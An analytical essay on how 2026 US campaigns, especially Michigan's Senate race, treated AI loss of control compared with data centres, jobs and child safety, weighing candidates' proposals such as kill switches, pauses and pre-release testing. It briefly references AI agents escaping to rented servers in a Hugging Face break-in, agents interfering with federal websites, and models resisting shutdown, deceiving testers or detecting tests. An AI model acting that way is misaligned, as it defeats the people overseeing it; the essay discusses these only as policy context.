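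Vance is the hardest to predict. Stokel-Walker described him as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster, but one who distrusts Silicon Valley. Vance dislikes large companies with unchecked power, yet he wants to leave them mostly free to build, and he reportedly helped Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called this a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. Galbraith, a critic, may be too quick to assume that Vance doesn't mean it, since Vance had already voiced the same suspicion of incumbents when he was in Paris.

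The midterms gave Vance a reason to reconsider. PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) described the party's defeat as historic and reported that he was weighing a presidential campaign. It also reported that he told Republicans on 1 December to address economic insecurity. Job loss fits that message more easily than loss of control does, although he promised in Paris that AI would "never replace human beings". If the new Congress sends Trump a bill on frontier AI in 2027, Vance will find it difficult to keep supporting smart regulation without saying whether the bill qualifies.

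## The Michigan Senate race

Vance went to Michigan in September 2026 to campaign for Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for an open Senate seat. Rogers had mocked fears about AI in March, but by August he wanted a pause on building data centres. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted conditions on data centres at the start of the year and was calling for a halt to frontier AI development by the end of the campaign. Two other Democrats who sought the seat, Mallory McMorrow and Haley Stevens, wanted to regulate AI without stopping it.

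### McMorrow's agenda

McMorrow, a state senator, released her AI plans over two days in May, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The first day was about jobs, according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* She proposed an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund, which would require companies that automate jobs away to pay for retraining and apprenticeships. A "token tax" on all companies that use AI would help fund aid programmes such as Medicaid.

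On the second day she called for a human in the loop, a person who makes or approves the decision, in health care, hiring and military technology. She also wanted stronger export controls on chips and government or third-party review of frontier models before deployment. MIRS's *McMorrow Wants Law That AI System Can't Kill Someone* (2026) reported that she wanted the law to forbid any AI system from deciding "on its own" to kill.

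The review is the most relevant of these measures to loss of control. A doctor who must approve an AI's diagnosis can overrule it, but wouldn't notice if the same model were copying itself to another company's servers. Export controls determine which countries get powerful chips, but don't make any model easier to stop. The review puts McMorrow at step 3 of the four-step scale. She left open whether the government or a private body would conduct it, which matters a lot because an official could refuse a release, while a private reviewer might only write a report.

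McMorrow rejected a moratorium as "wholly irresponsible and unsophisticated given this is a global arms race". She compared it to sticking one's head in the sand "until we can figure out what's going on", and said that Michiganders were using AI and did not entirely dislike it. But supporters of a pause want the time to figure out what is going on. Her own review could raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the reviewers couldn't tell whether people would be able to control a model, they would have to either hold it back, which is a pause for one company, or allow its release without knowing.

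McMorrow told Transformer that voters kept asking her about AI. At a brewery in a county that Trump had won by more than 24 points, a Presbyterian minister told her that "the greatest replacement is artificial intelligence". A construction worker wanted assurance that the data centre he was building wouldn't be used to spy on him or kill children abroad. The worker was worried about misuse rather than loss of control, and the minister went on to ask about billionaires and stolen data. AI workers and researchers had also told McMorrow about existential risks, and Anthropic employees had donated to her campaign. Her interest in pre-release review may therefore owe more to experts than to voters.

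### Stevens's record and El-Sayed's first proposals

Stevens, a member of the US House, had been less critical of the industry. She had promoted a bill to help small businesses adopt AI and backed funding for CAISI, the federal testing centre, but Transformer judged her "largely absent from negotiations on safeguards". More money for CAISI would help officials test models but wouldn't require companies to submit them. Her position in a July debate with El-Sayed was step 2. She argued for safeguards so that people in Michigan would benefit from AI, and did not want the state to miss out on innovation, according to Michigan Public's *Stevens' pragmatism takes on El-Sayed's progressivism in Michigan Senate debate* (2026).

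El-Sayed, a former Detroit health director, started with data centres. In January he published terms that companies should meet before building one, based on concerns about electricity bills, grid reliability, tap water and the industry's secrecy. None of these concerns was about losing control of AI, so they did not place him on the scale. As late as May, Transformer wrote that neither he nor Stevens had as comprehensive an AI agenda as McMorrow.

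That changed within weeks. In June El-Sayed released Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan to put AI "under human democratic control". Most of it concerns who owns and runs the companies:

- The public would own half of the largest AI companies, and every American would receive a yearly dividend.
- Publicly appointed or elected members would hold a majority of seats on the board of each frontier AI company.
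- Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to sell their controlling interests in frontier AI companies.
- Companies would pay a levy for automating work, which would fund education, unemployment benefits and loans to small businesses.

Stevens and McMorrow called for some regulation and job protections but stopped short of public ownership, WJR, a Detroit radio station, reported that month.

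Public control of the boards could help people keep control of the technology. Directors see what happens inside a company, and a majority of them could cancel a dangerous project without waiting for Congress. But a president who thinks the danger is a hoax could appoint directors who would speed such projects up. The dividend could also discourage caution, because it would give every household a small financial reason to want AI companies to keep growing.

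The last part of the June plan deals directly with safety. El-Sayed wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to evaluate frontier models before deployment, with independent testers looking for deception, manipulation and coercion. He also wanted companies to report incidents, and a treaty whose members could pause dangerous development. These proposals reach step 3. He named several instruments but did not specify what would happen to a company whose model failed.

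### What El-Sayed added in October

El-Sayed first called for a pause in AI development on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said the country was at a "break glass moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers' existential warning in call for AI pause*. Two days later he discussed existential risk with students at Michigan State University and again argued for regulating AI companies like public utilities, according to the headline and summary of Roth's *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (2026). On 13 September he made the same case for public oversight on national television, in an interview covered by CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI* (2026).

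El-Sayed's campaign published a second plan, *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), on 13 October, three weeks before the election. He said it adds to the June plan and that it builds on the Sanders and Casar bill but goes further. He justified it by citing the Hugging Face break-in and later reports that OpenAI's agents had interfered with federal websites.

| Subject | June | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
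| Pause | A treaty with authority to pause dangerous development | An immediate freeze on training and releasing the most powerful systems; new data centres wait too |
| Superintelligence | No ban | Permanent ban |
| AI that builds AI | Safety review, and limits on agents that create other agents | Permanent ban on recursive self-improvement |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Kill switches with regular drills; cloud and data centre operators must cut access on a lawful order |
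| Regulator | An independent agency that evaluates models before deployment | A cabinet-level agency that can inspect laboratories, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown |
| Incident reports | A reporting mechanism with no deadline | A report to the government within 24 hours |

Only the superintelligence ban and the kill switch are entirely new. The other four rows list tougher versions of measures El-Sayed already wanted in June. His proposed agency moves him to step 4 because he wants danger found in testing to trigger action automatically, and the agency could punish a company by keeping its product off the market.

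**The ban on superintelligence** would cover any AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks or could escape human control". The second criterion describes loss of control more directly than anything in the Sanders and Casar definition, which depends on whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. It is also very broad. If the July break-in counts as escaping human control, even though OpenAI could stop its agents, El-Sayed's ban would cover models that already exist.

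El-Sayed said recursive self-improvement is when "AI itself takes control of AI frontier research". This is narrower than the Sanders and Casar clause, which covers systems that greatly accelerate research. A laboratory whose models write most of the code while people choose the experiments could argue that people are still in control. The June rule would cover that laboratory because it requires a safety review for any AI used to build or improve other AI. El-Sayed needs both rules, since the ban alone would miss the most common case.

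El-Sayed's **kill switch** proposal includes two measures missing from the bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which he says covers part of what he wants. He would require regular drills and let the government order cloud operators to cut off a model's access. In the opening example, that order could stop the copies on rented computers if someone knew which computers they were on.

**The 24-hour reports** would be due whenever a system broke out of a test, accessed something without permission, or misled the people testing it. They would be required even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law mostly requires harm first. OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack two days after its monitoring raised an alert, so a deadline counted from the alert would have given the government a report only about a day before the public knew. If the 24 hours began with the escape, OpenAI would have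 missed the deadline before it knew there was anything to report. A law would also have to address tests meant to provoke deception, or the agency could receive a report every time one succeeded.

El-Sayed wants industry fees to fund the agency. He also wants a scientific board chosen from outside the agency and a rule against officials profiting later from the companies they regulate. The board and the rule are sensible protections against regulatory capture. The fees could be a problem if companies paid for each model they submitted, because the agency would lose income during a pause, just when it had to hire inspectors and write the rules.

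### Could the pause ever end?

El-Sayed gave two different conditions for ending the pause. Near the start of *AI Under Control*, he called for a halt to any further AI development until there are guardrails that "ensure all risks to human safety are eliminated". Later in the text, he called for a pause on the most powerful systems until there were real safety rules, a means of enforcing them, and certification from independent scientists that it was safe to go on.

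Nobody could meet the first condition as written. "All risks to human safety" includes misuse and ordinary mistakes as well as loss of control, so a single chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice would keep the pause going. Stopping new development wouldn't remove the risk from models that companies have already released, and American guardrails can't bind other countries, which create some of the risk.

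Even for loss of control alone, testers can't show that the risk is zero. A test can show that a model resists shutdown in a particular situation. If the model doesn't resist in 10,000 situations, that is encouraging, but it may still resist in the next one, or may have recognised that it was being tested. Ruling out the risk would take something closer to a mathematical proof of how the model will behave, and nobody has one for a large general-purpose system.

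The regulators El-Sayed wants to copy don't require this. The FDA approves drugs with known side effects when it judges that the benefits are greater, whereas El-Sayed's first condition would have kept every drug off the market. Nuclear regulators license reactors that have a small chance of an accident. Doctors who try to do no harm still prescribe medicines that harm a few of their patients.

The second condition is achievable, though a law would have to specify who picks the scientists and how many of them must agree. If the law required all of ten scientists to certify that development was safe, a single pessimist could prolong the pause for decades. If six were enough, the pause could end while four of them still thought the next model might kill everyone.

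The scientists would also need to know how much risk is acceptable. El-Sayed cited estimates as high as 10% for the chance that AI could end humanity within a decade. Reducing that to 1% would be a big improvement, but a 1% chance of killing eight billion people still means 80 million expected deaths, and few scientists would want to call that safe. Most would probably accept a one-in-a-billion chance. The law would have to set a level between the two, or at least specify who would.

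The first condition is probably campaign language and the second the policy, since the second is in the list of proposals and is much closer to something Congress could write into law. But the two would lead to very different votes. A senator who believed in the first would have to oppose every bill that let frontier development resume, even one that included everything else El-Sayed asked for.

### Rogers's changing statements

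Rogers is a former FBI agent who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and later advised and invested in technology companies. On 17 March he told College Republicans at Oakland University that people must be terrifying them with stories that AI would kill them and take their jobs. "Oh man, the fearmongering of all of that A.I. stuff," he said, in audio obtained by Heartland Signal (*Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears*, 2026).

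Seconds later Rogers described a video of autonomous Chinese robot soldiers that he had found "a little terrifying". He took the video to be real, but the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had already established that it was AI-generated. His two remarks are consistent, because he was worried about what China might do with AI, not about AI doing something that nobody wanted.

Rogers took the same approach in an undated Rogers for Senate statement, *Rogers Applauds White House AI Framework*. He welcomed a single national framework that would protect children online and shield communities from higher electricity bills, and described the choice as "lead the charge or fall behind". Those protections address near-term harms, so they don't count toward the scale.

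Mike Rogers's first public change was on data centres. He had supported the White House's plan to speed up permits for them, according to an investigation by The Lever quoted in the Michigan Democratic Party's *New Report*. *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked about his data centre policy on 20 August, he said "we need to take a pause, probably", because he wanted time to answer people's questions. He was talking about construction, not AI development. The Washington Examiner's *Mike Rogers backs data center moratorium* placed him among several Republican candidates who were turning against the spread of AI infrastructure.

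Vance's visit the following month didn't help Rogers. "I don't think data centers are that controversial," the vice president said, according to Abdul for U.S. Senate's *JD Vance Comes To Michigan To Push Data Centers For Mike Rogers* (2026). El-Sayed's campaign used the visit to point out that Rogers had up to $2.6 million invested in companies tied to data centres and big technology firms. That is fair for voters to know, but it explains his earlier support for faster permits better than his call for a pause, which would have hurt those investments.

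By 20 October Rogers had changed his position on AI itself, a subject he had treated as a joke in March. At a Detroit Economic Club forum, he and El-Sayed agreed that AI could be dangerous without federal guardrails (Solis, 2026, *Rogers, El-Sayed outline differing approaches to tariffs and AI*). That set him somewhat apart from Trump, who had called the danger a hoax. It also moves Rogers to step 2, though the guardrails he had in mind may have been little more than the child safety rules he already supported.

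Several things could have changed his mind. The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from AI companies came between his March and October remarks, and a former intelligence chairman might well take an autonomous cyberattack seriously. He was also in a close race against an opponent who kept quoting the word "fearmongering" at him. It is unclear from his statements which mattered more.

### Debates and advertisements

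The forum gave each candidate time to discuss AI, though they appeared separately. Their two televised debates were more heated. AI may have come up in either, but reporters focused on other subjects. *Rogers, El-Sayed Clash in First Michigan Senate Debate* (McClallen, 2026) listed the economy, immigration and national security. After the second debate, on 21 October, CBS News' *In final Michigan Senate debate, El-Sayed ties Rogers to Trump* (2026) led with Trump and with Rogers's claim that El-Sayed was untrustworthy.

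Most of the known advertising was also about something else:

- Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democrats, reserved $20 million of television time against Rogers, and Senate Majority PAC announced that the ads would be about tariffs and Medicaid.
- The conservative group AFP Action ran an ad called "Workhorse" that praised Rogers on spending, regulation and taxes, according to Apel (2026), in *Conservative group targets Michigan Senate race in ad spend*.
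- The pro-Israel group AIPAC made an ad against El-Sayed but shelved it after Rogers's allies asked the group not to advertise for him, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

This was typical of the country. In mid-September, Lesniewski (2026) found in *At the Races* that few campaign ads dealt with the risks of AI. He named one exception, an ad by Senator Mark Warner in Virginia.

In May, McMorrow said she expected the industry's super PACs to spend against her, as they had against Alex Bores in New York, and that "telling people what the money is makes that money toxic". Leading the Future had not entered the race at that point. The clearest link between the primary and the technology industry is indirect. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a group called A Stronger Michigan spent more than $12 million supporting Stevens, and that the watchdog Sludge had connected the group to a lobbyist whose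 firm represents Meta. The firm has other well-known clients, so the money can't be counted as spending on AI policy.

### The results

El-Sayed won the Democratic primary on 4 August. By mid-July, outside groups had spent $28 million to support Stevens or attack El-Sayed, and $2.3 million to help him. McMorrow was still running in mid-June. Rogers was unopposed in the Republican primary, according to Michigan Public's *AFL-CIO slams Republican U.S. Senate candidate Mike Rogers* (2026).

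CBS News (2026) projected early on 4 November that El-Sayed had beaten Rogers in the previous day's election, keeping the seat for the Democrats. *Mike Rogers Loses to Abdul El-Sayed in the Michigan Senate Race* (Arama, 2026) put El-Sayed's share of the vote at 52.53%, based on the count available that day.

El-Sayed won the primary before he called for a pause on AI, so his win was not a vote for one. The AI plan he was running on then was mostly about ownership. A poll published on 1 June already showed all three Democrats slightly ahead of Rogers. In October, a week after the second plan came out, forecasters at the Cook Political Report still rated the race a toss-up, and there was no sign by then that the plan had changed many votes.

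The two candidates also disagreed about nearly everything else. Chakraborty (2026), in *Abdul el Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan race*, named health care, the economy and foreign policy as their main clashes. NPR's *Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeats Republican Mike Rogers in key Michigan Senate race* (2026) described the campaign as a test of how a left-wing, anti-establishment candidate would do in a swing state. Israel had been an issue since the primary. Rogers had narrowly lost the race for Michigan's other Senate seat in 2024, when AI hardly featured in campaigns, and 2026 was a very bad year for his party. Any of these could account for El-Sayed's margin of about five points, and voters who cared about AI could have chosen him for his position on data centres or jobs rather than on losing control of AI.

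El-Sayed called for a halt to frontier AI development and still won the election in a competitive state with a large manufacturing industry. Candidates who stayed quiet in August because they feared that calling for a pause would sound extreme now have one counterexample.

El-Sayed takes his seat in January 2027, when the Sanders and Casar bill lapses. He can co-sponsor the bill if its sponsors reintroduce it, or write his own bill that includes his drills and 24-hour reports. He would then have to choose which of his two conditions for ending the pause to include in the text.

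## Loss of control compared with jobs, child safety and data centres in the 2026 campaign

El-Sayed's call to halt frontier AI development was unusual even among candidates who campaigned on AI. Several organisations counted what candidates wrote, said or advertised about AI in 2026. The Washington Post compared topics and found that data centres came up far more often than any other. No known count of campaign material tracks loss of control separately, so the number of candidates who raised it is unknown.

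### What candidates put on their websites

The Post analysed campaign websites in August and found that candidates in 40% of races listed AI or data centres as an issue, according to Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*. That put AI ahead of Israel, manufacturing and cryptocurrency, and just behind guns. *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, by Desjardins and Anderson, reports that candidates in at least 45 states had mentioned AI, and that data centres made up the largest share of the AI policies "by far".

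The 40% is a share of races, not of candidates, so one candidate with a few lines about data centres may be enough to include a race that five people are contesting. The Post also split the subject into seven topics and compared the parties:

| Topic | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad harms of AI | 90% | 10% |
| Data centres | 84% | 16% |
| Use by police and the military | 77% | 23% |
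| Child safety | 76% | 24% |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% |
| Broad benefits of AI | 70% | 30% |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% |

Every row of the table adds up to 100%, so the figures must be each party's share of the candidates who raised a topic. Gizmodo misread the first row as meaning that Democrats who made AI an issue spoke about broad harms 90% of the time. Suppose 20 candidates wrote about broad harms, 18 of them Democrats, and 500 wrote about jobs, 360 of them Democrats. The table would show 90% and 72%, although jobs came up 25 times as often. The percentages therefore don't show whether jobs or child safety came second to data centres.

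The Post's table has no row for loss of control. A candidate who warned that models might escape could be in the row for broad harms, alongside one who complained about "AI slop" (low-quality text and pictures made with AI), or in the row for national security. Manley's page would fit in most of the rows. The timing also matters, because the Post did its work after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in but before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and El-Sayed published his October plan.

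### Advertisements and winners

Two of the other counts come from advocacy groups that want Democrats to campaign against large technology companies. For *The AI Election* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project searched broadcast captions and Meta's and Google's public ad libraries from 1 July to 30 October. It found what it calls "tech accountability" messages from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns, in 136 races for Congress or governor. The group thinks this is an undercount because it could not search streaming television or some local stations.

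Tech Oversight's search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "superintelligence" or even "AI". The search could easily have missed an ad about rogue models that didn't also attack Big Tech. It could also have missed a Republican ad about beating China, so the gap between the parties is partly a result of the search terms. Tech Oversight noted that some candidates were "warning of AI's dangers", but gave no number and listed this among the less common themes. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption.

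The Absecon Group, a political consultancy, searched only for ads about data centres. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the group found 717 campaigns with such ads on Meta's platforms and YouTube, in contests from the US Senate down to county commissions. Of the 685 campaigns that took a clear position, 636 criticised data centres or wanted more regulation, and 10 defended them. Greenwood's party figures (342 Democratic, 236 Republican and 58 other campaigns) add up to 636, so they probably describe only those 636 campaigns, not all 717.

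Most of these campaigns spent less than $500 on the ads. All the campaigns together spent about $3.26 million, including $437,238 by Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign in Ohio. The number of campaigns is therefore a better measure of how far the subject had spread than of how many voters saw an ad on it.

Including television ads changes the totals considerably. From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mention data centres in races for Congress and governor, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Spending was nearly equal for the two parties' candidates, although Democrats ran 127 different ads and Republicans ran 67. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) counted 42 broadcast ads about data centres in the first half of the year and 55 in July and August alone. After the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were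 the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) put spending on the Democratic side at $140 million. That higher figure probably reflects both a steep rise in spending in the last two months and a different definition of an ad about data centres.

There is no known total for ads on loss of control, or for broader ads on the risks of AI like Mark Warner's.

The second advocacy group, the Progressive Change Institute, studied people instead of ads. For Progressive Change Institute's *How Dems Ran 2026*, it went through the debates, speeches, press quotes, ads, social media posts and websites of 62 Democrats who won competitive races for the House or Senate. It found that:

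- 60 wanted new limits on data centres;
- 54 wanted to rein in or regulate Big Tech and AI companies;
- 48 attacked tax breaks for Big Tech and data centres.

The institute sometimes counts candidates on little evidence. It lists Bobby Pulido of Texas as an opponent of tax breaks on the basis of a single question from a video, "Do they need tax abatements?" It also looked only at winners. If the Democrats who lost competitive races wanted the same limits on data centres, which seems likely, the figure of 60 out of 62 doesn't show whether the position won votes.

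None of the institute's 17 issue headings covers loss of control, so its entries can omit what candidates want done about it. It records positions on tax breaks for El-Sayed, based on an ad about Mike Rogers's investments, and for Jon Ossoff, based on a debate answer about $70 billion for data centre developers. One of the two wanted to freeze frontier AI development and the other wanted inspectors in the laboratories. Both may be among the 54 candidates listed as wanting to regulate technology companies, but that group could also include a candidate who only wanted privacy rules.

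The Brookings Institution's studies of congressional primaries have the most suitable design, because they include losing candidates and both parties. Kamarck and Muchnick (2026), in *Electability over ideology*, examined which issues candidates in the 2026 primaries addressed and avoided. For the 2024 study in the same series, *What we know about the 2024 Democratic and Republican parties*, a team of coders read the websites, social media and public interviews of all 2,048 people on the primary ballots, and met twice a week to keep their judgements consistent. But coders use a sheet written in advance, and if it has no entry for loss of control, the results can't distinguish candidates who wrote about it at length from those who never mentioned it. No count of candidates who raised loss of control is known from this series.

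The closest attempts to measure this cover members of Congress. Newsweek rated every sitting member from AI sceptic to AI booster on safety, jobs, regulation, national security and data centres. The parties' averages were close on everything except data centres, where Republicans scored 3.64 out of 5 and Democrats 1.97. "Safety" could include both chatbots for teenagers and models that evade shutdown, so readers cannot tell from a member's safety score what that member is worried about.

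*What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to the question. Its author had one AI model research the public statements of each member of Congress and another score the member's concern about existential risk. Few members had publicly taken artificial general intelligence seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in one party. The author warns that the scores are subjective and noisy. The scores also leave out challengers such as El-Sayed and Manley, who had never sat in Congress.

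Some candidates certainly raised loss of control, but it is unclear how many. At least 22 elected politicians responded to Coxon within a day, and a proper count might find 30 candidates or 200. The figures do support the view that most of the money and most of the repeated messages went to other issues.

### Typical promises on each subject

On **job loss**, candidates mostly proposed ways to raise and spend money. McMorrow and Senator Mark Kelly each wanted companies to pay into a fund for workers, and Bores wanted a dividend. The Center for Humane Technology's campaign guide, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, instead suggested tax breaks for companies that keep and retrain their workers. The public, rather than the companies, would pay for those tax breaks.

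Proposals on **child safety** included bans on particular uses and letting families sue. McMorrow's plan would ban phones in classrooms and stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that his party was split over whether to make platforms liable for harm or only require transparency and parental controls.

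Candidates who addressed **data centres** usually promised a moratorium or a set of conditions. Christina Bohannan, who won a House seat in Iowa, said that no data centre should raise utility bills, pollute, use excess water or receive federal tax breaks, and that communities must be able to refuse one. Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed a "conditional moratorium", according to WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*. The table compares these promises with the proposals on loss of control.

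| | Job loss | Child safety | Data centres | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical promise | Retraining fund, token tax, dividend | Age limits, chatbot rules, liability | Moratorium, or companies pay for their own power | Tests before release, kill switch, pause |
| Who acts | Congress and tax officials | Congress, states, schools and courts | Councils, states and utility regulators; Congress on tax breaks | Mostly a new federal regulator |
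| Trigger | A company automates work, or employment falls | A child uses a product or comes to harm | A developer applies to build | A failed test, an escape, or a computing threshold |
| Who pays | AI companies, employers or taxpayers | Mostly developers | Data centre owners | Developers; often taxpayers for the regulator |
| Enforcement | Tax collection | Fines and lawsuits | Refusal of a permit | Fines, withdrawal of the model, prison in the strictest bill |
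| Existing law | Unemployment benefits, apprenticeships | Product liability, if AI counts as a product | Building permits, electricity regulation | SB 53, the RAISE Act |
| Could voters see the result? | Yes, as a payment or a course | Partly, in what an app lets a child do | Yes for construction, less clearly for bills | Rarely, since success means that nothing happens |

The last row is probably the most important for a campaign. A governor who stops a data centre can show voters the result, but if a kill switch law prevents an AI agent from escaping, nobody outside the company may ever hear of it. Until the first serious incident, voters couldn't tell a working law from a useless one. Public drills or published test results would help, but they are much less tangible than a cheque or a lower bill.

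It is also easier to tell when a promise about data centres applies. A permit application is signed and dated, whereas a regulator can detect a dangerous model only if the tests are good enough. This advantage disappears when a candidate attaches conditions like Bohannan's. To judge whether a data centre will raise bills, officials must forecast demand, fuel prices and the cost of new power lines over many years, and the company can later blame any increase on something else. Such forecasts are much more familiar than tests of whether a model will evade control, but they still leave much to dispute.

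In the row on who acts, local and state candidates have the advantage. Data centres need local permits, as Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) pointed out, so a council can refuse one. Members of Congress have less direct influence, through taxes or national rules. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to keep households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed to pass, Newsweek reported.

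The campaign often obscured the details of candidates' positions. Francesca Hong, who ran for governor of Wisconsin, wanted a moratorium on data centres, while David Crowley, who beat her for the Democratic nomination, preferred a more moderate approach. The Republican candidate, Tom Tiffany, then called Crowley "Data Center David", and many of Hong's supporters shared the attacks. Semafor's *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* described the policy differences between Crowley and Tiffany as minor.

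### Why near-term harms lead

The best-supported explanation is that the costs of data centres are local. William Lawrence, who won the Democratic primary and then the general election in Michigan's 7th district, had not planned to campaign on data centres. He took up the issue because voters kept raising it, according to *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026). In June, *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reported that more than 200 data centres were going up in dozens of competitive House districts. The same analysis found data centres planned or under construction in 40 of 69 competitive districts, according to SEJ's *What Most Battleground House Districts Have In Common*.

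Nearby construction can't be the whole explanation, though. The Progressive Change Institute found that 47 of 49 winning House Democrats in competitive races wanted more oversight of data centres. If all 49 were from those 69 districts, at least seven of the 47 would have had no data centre planned or under construction in June. The two lists of districts differ, so the exact number means little, but some candidates almost certainly campaigned against data centres when their own districts had none planned or under construction.

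Electricity bills are part of the reason, because a data centre can raise them well beyond its own district. People also use data centres to express a broader unease. Brookings called them "a convenient proxy", since it is hard to fight what technology companies release but easy to organise against something that needs a local permit. Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, told Axios that data centres were "just one manifestation" of people's anxiety about AI. If Brookings and Flaherty are right, the ad counts partly reflect worry about AI itself, though that worry could be about jobs or billionaires at least as easily as about models that nobody can stop.

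**Ready-made laws** only partly explain why candidates talked more about other AI issues than about loss of control. Candidates could copy permit rules, moratoria and product liability, and by June legislators in more than ten states had introduced bills to pause data centre construction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But California had had a frontier AI law since September 2025, and Manley wrote a detailed plan for models by borrowing from a published framework. Candidates also talked about job loss, although there were few laws on AI and jobs to copy.

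The explanation works better for lower offices. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, with more than 86% in favour. No city could enforce a test of frontier models in the same way, and the council in Bloomington could only call on others to act. Many of the 717 campaigns in Absecon's count were for local offices, whose holders have some power over data centre construction but almost none over AI laboratories.

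**Campaign advice** also focused mostly on other issues. The Center for Humane Technology's guide for candidates suggested wording on five issues: the public's say over AI, jobs, companies' accountability, children, and secrecy about powerful systems. Only the last comes close to loss of control. Under it, the group warned of "catastrophic scenarios" and of systems that can outsmart cybersecurity experts, but never described a system that people can't stop. It suggested comparing AI with cars, which must have working brakes and airbags.

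The policies under that heading were mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could help with loss of control. A candidate who followed the guide might therefore support a useful measure without mentioning that danger. This would be sensible campaigning, but voters would have no reason to expect the tests to cover escape or deception, and a legislator could later drop those parts of the tests without breaking a promise.

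There is little evidence that such advice caused the silence. Lawrence learned about data centres from voters, and Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages in polls before paying for ads, so advisers may mostly be repeating poll results. Politicians could also see the opportunity themselves. An adviser to a progressive House member told Axios that many Democrats in Congress saw AI and affordability as winning issues. Axios (2026) reported in January that Hawley was betting that children's safety, job fears and rising costs could turn Republicans against the industry. His own bill, however, would test models for loss of control.

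**Fear of super PACs** is the hardest explanation to test, because candidates who keep quiet out of fear rarely admit it. Leading the Future had raised $125 million to hamper candidates who wanted regulation, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, and Bores said House leaders had reportedly warned Democrats in competitive districts not to talk about AI. If they did, few Democrats followed the warning for long. By November, 54 of the 62 winners in the institute's study had called for regulating Big Tech and AI companies, in the districts where a hostile super PAC could do the most damage.

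Fear might still explain why candidates attacked data centres and tax breaks but not frontier models. A candidate who looked at Bores's case could have concluded that the industry tolerates complaints about electricity bills better than safety laws. But $18 million also went to supporting him, so the lesson is unclear.

In February the most vocal critics of data centres were often underdog candidates, according to *Underdog Democrats lean into data center concerns* (Cama, Davidson and Fertig, 2026). Even El-Sayed avoided calling for a moratorium at first. He said in June that he did not want to "inadvertently exit the playing field" and leave policy to people who wanted no limits. *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (The Washington Post, 2026) found that Republicans' public statements then turned sharply negative within six months. In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas,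 who had once courted the industry, paused construction. Concern about loss of control could spread from outsiders to governors in the same way. That would require something to raise concern as electricity bills did for data centres, and so far the only possibilities are incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

### Do near-term rules distract from control?

One argument is that jobs, child safety and data centres distract from loss of control because legislators have limited time and voters have limited attention. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and a member who has voted for a child safety bill can tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI. Opponents of the industry may also spend years winning fights over water and tax breaks while companies build their data centres elsewhere. On this view, a popular promise that doesn't address frontier models is worse than no promise,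 because it satisfies the demand for action.

The opposite case is that near-term rules build the means of control. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that federal action on data centres would let policymakers change their approach to AI policy as a whole and address companies' control over it. The institute is mostly concerned with corporate power, but its reasoning also applies to losing control of AI. To stop a dangerous model, a government needs to know where the computers are, have the legal power to give orders about them, and employ people who understand them, and it has none of these by default.

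Which side is right depends a good deal on the rule in question:

- If the law treats AI as a product, as the Center for Humane Technology recommends, a family could sue over a chatbot, and a company whose servers an escaped agent attacked might be able to use the same principle. Such cases can also bring internal test results into the open.
- Audits of chatbots for children would need independent auditors with access to models. Some of them could learn to test for deception or resistance to shutdown, although that takes different skills.
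- Reports on each data centre's energy use, which Sanders proposed in March, would help officials find large training runs.
- A token tax would give tax officials a record of how much customers use each company's models. It would not show what a model does inside the company.
- A ban on phones in classrooms, a retraining fund or a promise to pay for new power lines would do nothing for control, however worthwhile they may be for other reasons.

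So a rule helps if it makes a company open its models, records or computers to outsiders. Candidates more often promise rules that don't help, because they only affect where money goes or where companies build. The Progressive Change Institute's figures are not encouraging for supporters of the second view, because nearly all the winners favoured limits on data centres, most often because of cost.

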